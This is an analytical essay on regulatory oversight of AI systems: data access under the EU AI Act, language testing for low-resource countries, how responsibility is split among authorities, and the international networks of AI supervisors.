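How much a feed reveals depends on what it contains. Suppose a lender's formula adds up 20 pieces of information about each applicant, each multiplied by a secret weight, plus a fixed starting score. Anyone who sees the information and exact scores of 21 suitably different applicants can work out all 20 weights and the starting score by solving 21 equations. A more complex model would take many more examples, but a daily feed supplies them. A thief who broke into the authority's computers could use them to copy the product. A feed containing only quarterly approval rates for two groups would reveal almost nothing about the weights.

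A firm cannot withhold information from an authority simply because it is secret. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a firm claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The AI Act takes a similar approach by giving authorities access and binding them to confidentiality.

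Article 78 of the Act also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. This complicates Zandermann's evidence libraries, which are meant to preserve what officials learn. An authority could comply by keeping its findings, such as "the model penalised overdrafts after rates rose", and deleting the loan records behind them.

Approval rates are harder to check by ethnicity, because firms that use the Omnibus's exception for correcting bias may not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it. A lender relying on the exception could not send the authority a list of applicants with their ethnic origins. It could calculate the approval rates itself and send those, but officials would then have to trust its calculations or check them on site. Approval rates can also expose individuals in small groups. If a branch had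 two applicants from group B and reports an approval rate of zero for that group, anyone who knows who they are can tell that both were refused.

In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on something like a data feed. Latvia's tax authority wanted a car advertising website to supply sellers' details every month, with no end date. The court held that data protection law does not forbid such demands, but the authority may collect only the data it needs for a specific purpose, and for no longer than necessary. A quarterly report from lenders under suspicion would probably pass this test, but a permanent, detailed feed about every customer of every high-risk system probably would not, unless legislators could show that a more limited measure would be inadequate.

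### Countries with few resources

Most countries will not run live feeds, regardless of what the law allows. In November 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity, shortly before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) explains that the General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to inform policy without prescribing it.

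The brief finds that a country does not need to build the most advanced models to benefit from AI. It can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build its own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Adapting an open model takes rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel thinks investment in data and their governance is the most reusable kind, and also the scarcest.

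Its findings on language matter most for supervisors. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that in some of them users can get around a model's safety protections more easily. A certificate based on tests in English could therefore be misleading in Morocco, where many people speak Darija, a dialect of Arabic. The panel advises testing systems in local languages and dialects before public services use them.

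Richer countries are an imperfect model. According to Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, 83% of OECD members have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. A poorer country that required a simple assessment before setting up a new agency would arguably be ahead of many of them.

Zandermann's cheapest level requires an official to lead on AI, a simple library of cases and membership of international peer networks. If the official spends half of her 220 working days on the library, and each case takes two days to investigate and write up, she can record 55 cases a year. She needs a computer and a common format but no access to any company's systems. However, about two billion people were offline in 2026, and they cannot use a web portal to complain about an automated decision on their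 benefits. The official would also need to collect complaints through offices, phone lines and local organisations.

This level should also include some testing, which Zandermann leaves for later. Suppose native speakers write 300 questions about public benefits in both French and Darija, and a government chatbot answers 90% correctly in French and 75% in Darija. The 15-point gap is nearly five times its standard error of about 3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The official can run this test without a live feed, source code or the developer's cooperation, and can repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model. She should keep some questions secret so that the supplier cannot train the chatbot on the answers.

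## One authority or many

Several authorities often share responsibility for the same AI system, so an official who finds a fault in it may have no power to correct it. A government can create one AI regulator, or it can keep several and make them work together.

### A hiring system under four laws

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks applicants for store manager jobs. The software learned from the careers of past managers, and it marks down anyone with a long gap in their work history. Many of those people are women who stopped work to look after children. Of 400 men and 400 women who apply, the software shortlists 80 men (20%) and 52 women (13%).

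Four public bodies could take up the case, each under its own law:

| Body | Its main question | What it can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | May the chain use these data, and does a person make the final decision? | Order the chain to stop, or fine it |
| Equality body | Does the software put women at a disadvantage without good reason? | Help an applicant go to court |
| Labour inspectorate | Did the chain inform its staff's representatives, where the law requires it? | Order the chain to comply, or penalise it |
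| Market surveillance authority | Did the provider test the software for bias and document the results? | Order a correction or withdrawal |

If twelve rejected applicants complain and each body receives three complaints, each may see too few to open an investigation. The bodies can also give the chain conflicting instructions. Data protection law requires the chain to delete rejected applications once it no longer needs them, but the equality body may want them months later as evidence. The chain can satisfy both requirements only if the data protection and equality bodies agree on how long it should keep the files.

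The market surveillance authority mostly has to wait until December 2027 to act on hiring software, when the AI Act's high-risk duties for it begin. The other authorities can act now, so a country that leaves hiring software to that authority alone would lose a year of possible enforcement.

### Spain and the Netherlands

A central regulator makes the most of scarce specialists. An engineer can test a supermarket's software one week and a bank's the next, whereas separate regulators would each have to hire their own engineer or do without. People with complaints have one place to send them, and firms get one answer about what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means.

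Spain has come closest to this model with its dedicated agency, AESIA. But AESIA works alongside specialist regulators for banking, insurance and elections, as Marc Rotenberg notes in UNESCO's collection *Pathways on Capacity Building*.

The Netherlands gives the main role to authorities that already oversee a particular sector. Huub Janssen, who is responsible for AI supervision at the Dutch regulator RDI, explains this choice in Futurium's *Implementing the AI Act In Practice Panel*. He argues that supervisors cannot judge AI in a medical device without considering the medical setting it is meant for. Similarly, in hiring, an employment specialist is more likely to know which career gaps an employer may lawfully consider.

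Several authorities can also back each other up. If three each have a 40% chance of noticing the supermarket's bias, and their chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. But each may look less carefully because it expects the others to act. If that cuts each one's chance to 15%, the combined chance falls to 39%, slightly below the 40% chance of a single regulator working alone.

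Most governments have chosen something closer to the Dutch model. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* compared the 14 national plans available at the time and found that they mostly divided market surveillance among existing institutions. Data protection authorities usually got part of the work, though some countries left them out. In Luxembourg, a bill would instead make the data protection authority, the CNPD, the national supervisor for AI, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act and Data Act*.

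No country can yet show that its model works better, because the high-risk duties have not taken effect. A small country could reasonably have its authorities share one technical team and one complaints desk, while leaving each decision to the authority with expertise in the field. It would get most of the benefit of a central regulator without moving legal powers between institutions.

### "Who does it" before "what must be done"

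Carlos Moreira Antunes, of Portugal's National Cybersecurity Centre, thinks European officials argue about responsibilities too early. When they face something new, they divide it into specialised areas and seldom recombine them. Antunes blames their methods and culture for this more than the technology.

He traces the habit partly to two legal principles. Legality means that an authority may act only within the law, and officials who read this rigidly wait for new legislation before acting. Subsidiarity means that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. He argues that in practice national regulators either wait for Brussels or interpret European rules in their own way. The debate then moves from what the technology requires to which institution should be in charge.

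Antunes proposes that authorities follow a technology through its whole life, from testing to updates and failures. A coordinating body would regularly bring together everyone involved, form joint teams and distribute information. He considers the Dutch and Cypriot plans for the AI Act examples of this approach. A coordinator reduces the number of working relationships. Ten authorities that deal with each other directly need 45 (10 × 9 ÷ 2), but they need only ten if they work through a coordinator.

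His main tool is a "regulatory card", a running record of a product's tests, release, updates, incidents, inspections and contacts with regulators. The card for the supermarket's software might show that the provider retrained it in March, that women began complaining to the equality body in May, and that the data protection authority requested documents in June. An official who saw all three entries would have good reason to examine the March update.

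However, Antunes does not say who could read a card or which law would allow it. An authority that gets information under one law cannot always share it with a body that enforces a different one, so someone has to settle "who does it" before the card can work. The question also matters to people with complaints, as Denmark's missing supervisor showed.

Antunes's model comes from cybersecurity, where problems spread quickly and most of those affected want the same thing. His example is WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files for ransom in 2017 and reached 150 countries in a day. A hospital under attack has good reason to call the authorities, but the supermarket may prefer that nobody examines its shortlist. The "friendly and proactive" supervision that Antunes recommends is therefore less likely to be enough for the supermarket.

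He offers Portugal's experience as evidence that cooperation works. His centre runs a network of seven regional support centres, an observatory, a training platform and groups where organisations share information about threats. These are sensible to copy, but he gives no figures on whether they prevented attacks or helped regulators act faster.

### Rotenberg's toolkit for cooperation

In his paper, Rotenberg starts from the fact that a fault in one country can appear in another. If one authority finds that a credit-scoring system disadvantages certain groups, others can check similar systems before anyone complains. He argues that no authority can have all the expertise it needs, and that firms will exploit differences between countries if regulators work alone. Authorities would share what they learn, including incident reports, test methods, decisions and early observations of the market,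 but they would stay independent and countries would not have to adopt the same laws.

He also proposes a set of routines:

- a world map showing which authority supervises AI in each country and sector;
- an annual survey of investigations, staff and problems;
- non-binding guides to good practice;
- regular meetings, with closed sessions for confidential matters;
- a programme lasting several years, so that the work does not restart with each grant.

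The map may be the most useful item for its cost, because officials cannot ask for help if they don't know whom to call. The EU has started making a version of it. Roberto Viola, who headed the European Commission's digital department, wrote to governments asking for a list of their authorities, each one's powers and a single point of contact.

Rotenberg's precedents include the consumer protection authorities that carry out joint "sweeps", in which many countries check websites for the same unfair practice. A sweep of hiring software could find bias that no single authority could establish. Suppose an authority submits 200 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The software prefers the man in 24 pairs and the woman in 14, and treats both applicants the same in the rest. Chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. If ten authorities each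 get the same result, the totals are 240 and 140, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million.

The authorities would need to test the same version of the software, but they could pool their results without exchanging trade secrets or personal data. Pooling suits poorer countries particularly well, since each contributes a small test and receives the combined result.

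UNESCO's editors similarly call for coordination, both among a country's own authorities and between countries, in their introduction to the two papers. They report that participants in the Paris roundtable did not call for one particular model. The collection's concluding remarks add that authorities asked for practical guidance beyond legal texts. They name three networks as important for providing it, and these are at very different stages.

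### European and Nordic-Baltic networks

The European Working Group of Competent Authorities on AI is the most established of the three. Janssen, its chair, says it began before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It is open to authorities that want to take part. Antunes, whose centre chairs its cybersecurity work, says small groups study particular topics and report back to all the members. At a meeting in Lisbon in March 2025, officials discussed nine subjects, including banned practices, sandboxes and incident reports.

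NoBaReg's *Annotated agenda* (2025) for April summarizes that meeting. NoBaReg is the Nordic-Baltic group named in UNESCO's concluding remarks. Its members were interested in a training exercise from the UNESCO project that simulated an authority's response to an incident, and they discussed adapting it to other laws. Officials can learn from such an exercise without a live case or confidential evidence.

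But the same agenda, from about eight months before UNESCO published the collection, states that AI is "no longer part of NoBaReg's current mandate". Nordic Co-operation's *Working group on regulatory issues related to digitalisation* says the group was set up in 2022 to work on subjects including the AI Act. By 2025 the group was concentrating on data laws, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Nordic-Baltic Working Group on EU Regulation*. Estonia still approached it about cooperating on AI sandboxes, which suggests that the need for cooperation on AI remained after the group's mandate had changed.

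NoBaReg had about 1 million Danish kroner (some 134,000 euros) for its projects until October 2026. Its *Annotated agenda* (2025) for June records a decision to devote part of its effort to mapping the boards that oversee the EU's digital laws. Officials evidently find it hard to keep track of the bodies meant to coordinate them.

One of those bodies is the AI Board, where member states discuss how to apply the AI Act. The European Commission says the Board's role is to help national authorities apply the Act consistently and share expertise. The EU's data protection supervisor attends as an observer. The Board issues advice but cannot overrule a national authority that interprets the Act differently from the others.

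The people who handle cases meet in a separate group under the Board. The AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups* asked governments to nominate members by 15 September 2025. This group is also the cooperation group for market surveillance that EU product law requires, so it is the natural place to plan joint tests of hiring software.

### How one authority can ask another for help

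Voluntary networks rely on goodwill, but EU authorities also have legal duties to help each other. The AI Act takes these duties from the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020.

Suppose the supermarket is in Portugal and the software's provider is in Ireland. If the Portuguese authority cannot get the provider's test results after every reasonable effort, it can send a reasoned request to its Irish counterpart. The Irish authority must investigate if necessary and supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. The Portuguese authority can also ask its counterpart to take enforcement measures against the provider.

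The Irish authority may refuse if Portugal has not shown that it needs the information, or if complying would substantially impair the Irish authority's own work. An understaffed authority could often use the second reason. Mutual assistance therefore depends on each country having enough staff, and the countries where many technology firms are based will probably receive the most requests.

The Act also allows joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more countries, with the AI Office coordinating. Joint investigations could save work in a case like the supermarket's if the provider sells the same software across Europe. But mutual assistance between market surveillance authorities does not by itself involve equality bodies or labour inspectorates. The Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal tried to fill part of this gap by requiring market surveillance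 authorities and bodies that protect fundamental rights to assist each other.

### UNESCO's global network

The Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, or GNAIS, is meant to extend cooperation beyond Europe. Sources disagree about when it began. A January 2026 update to *UNESCO announces new AI project* (Werner, 2023) says it was created in December 2025, but CNPD's *Announcement* (2026) says it was officially launched on 26 June 2025 at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* also places the launch at that forum.

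The June date is correct. The network already had members two days before the launch, when they discussed its priorities in a closed session that the CNPD attended (CNPD, 2025). It then held its first formal meeting in Paris, on a Monday according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. This was probably 29 September 2025, the day before UNESCO's second roundtable for supervisory authorities in the same city.

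At the Paris meeting, members reviewed the network's terms of reference, its training material and proposed work plans. RDI suggested how to organise subgroups. Members also get access to a collection of case studies, according to Okaz.

CNPD and the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) now co-chair the network. CNPD is a data protection regulator, while SDAIA carries out Saudi Arabia's national AI strategy and has Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as its chairman, according to Indiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom's rise in global AI governance bodies*. Rotenberg stresses that supervisors should be independent, and an agency that promotes a government's AI programme may struggle to supervise it impartially. Excluding such agencies would make the network more independent but much less global, since in many countries the same officials promote and regulate AI.

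Africa is particularly underrepresented in the network. UNESCO held an information session in Libreville, Gabon, on 31 March 2026 for ministries, regulators, researchers and civil society groups. Gabon had not yet joined, and *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), from the Shanghai university SUFE, quotes a UNESCO official as saying it would be the first French-speaking African country to do so. Gabon was still preparing its national AI strategy, so it could use the network's advice while it decides who should supervise AI.

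GNAIS has offered its members meetings, training and case studies. It does not appear to have published a joint investigation or a common position on a particular system. That is a thin record after 17 months, though not unusual for a new network whose members have different laws and powers.

An EU authority in the network can share experience with regulators outside the EU, but it has no evident legal basis for sharing confidential evidence from EU investigations. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to give confidential information to those regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Joining a network for exchanging good practice does not create such an arrangement. CNPD could tell SDAIA that a type of hiring software tends to penalise career gaps, but it could not hand over the provider's test data without one.

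Rotenberg anticipates this problem and proposes a secure online repository, hosted or coordinated by UNESCO, with rules that separate public, shared and confidential material. Authorities could often convey the main lesson in an anonymised summary. Such summaries would work well for warnings but less well for a joint case, in which officials need to know which company they are investigating and see the evidence themselves.

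### What older networks have achieved

Rotenberg presents data protection and banking as models for AI supervisors. He does not discuss the slow or failed cases in those fields, which reveal more than the supervisors' meetings do.

Data protection authorities can agree on principles quickly. In February 2026, 61 of them issued a joint statement on AI systems that create realistic images of people without their consent, according to *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks* (2026), from Malta's authority, the IDPC. Such a statement sets out what regulators around the world expect of companies, but it does not force companies to comply.

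Cross-border cases are harder to handle. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads the investigation. On the day the law took effect in May 2018, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram. The cases went to the Irish authority, which fined Meta, the owner of both platforms, 390 million euros at the end of 2022, more than four and a half years later. The Irish authority had initially accepted Meta's main legal argument. It changed its decision only after authorities in other countries objected and the European Data Protection Board, which settles such disputes, overruled it.

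The Board also led to a larger fine in a case against WhatsApp. Ireland had proposed 30 to 50 million euros, and the final fine in 2021 was 225 million. Cooperation corrected what other authorities saw as leniency because the Board could issue a binding decision. Neither GNAIS nor the AI Board has this power.

Having no lead authority can be worse. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photos on the internet, had no European base. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch authority added 30.5 million in 2024. All four investigated much the same conduct, and there is no sign that the company has paid.

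Banking supervisors had a similar experience under more pressure. Rotenberg recommends their "colleges", in which the supervisors of an international bank share information and coordinate. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors of Fortis, a large banking group, had cooperated for years before the financial crisis. On 28 September 2008 the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to rescue it together, but five days later the Dutch government bought the group's Dutch operations. The supervisors' exchange of information had not prepared the countries to divide losses between them. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks.

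The AI Act avoids one weakness of the GDPR, because a national authority does not have to wait for the provider's home country to act. Portugal could restrict the hiring software on its own market even if Ireland did nothing. If neither another country nor the Commission objected within three months, the measure would count as justified and the other countries would have to take appropriate action too. The Omnibus gives the AI Office most of the supervision of systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, much as the euro area centralised supervision of its largest banks.

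The EU also adopted a law in 2025 to speed up data protection cases. It generally gives authorities 15 months to investigate a cross-border complaint, with extensions for complex ones, but applies only from April 2027. The AI Act's 30-day limit for answering requests for information is a better start. The market surveillance group under the AI Board could show whether the limit works by publishing how many requests get a useful answer in time and how many authorities refuse because they are too busy.
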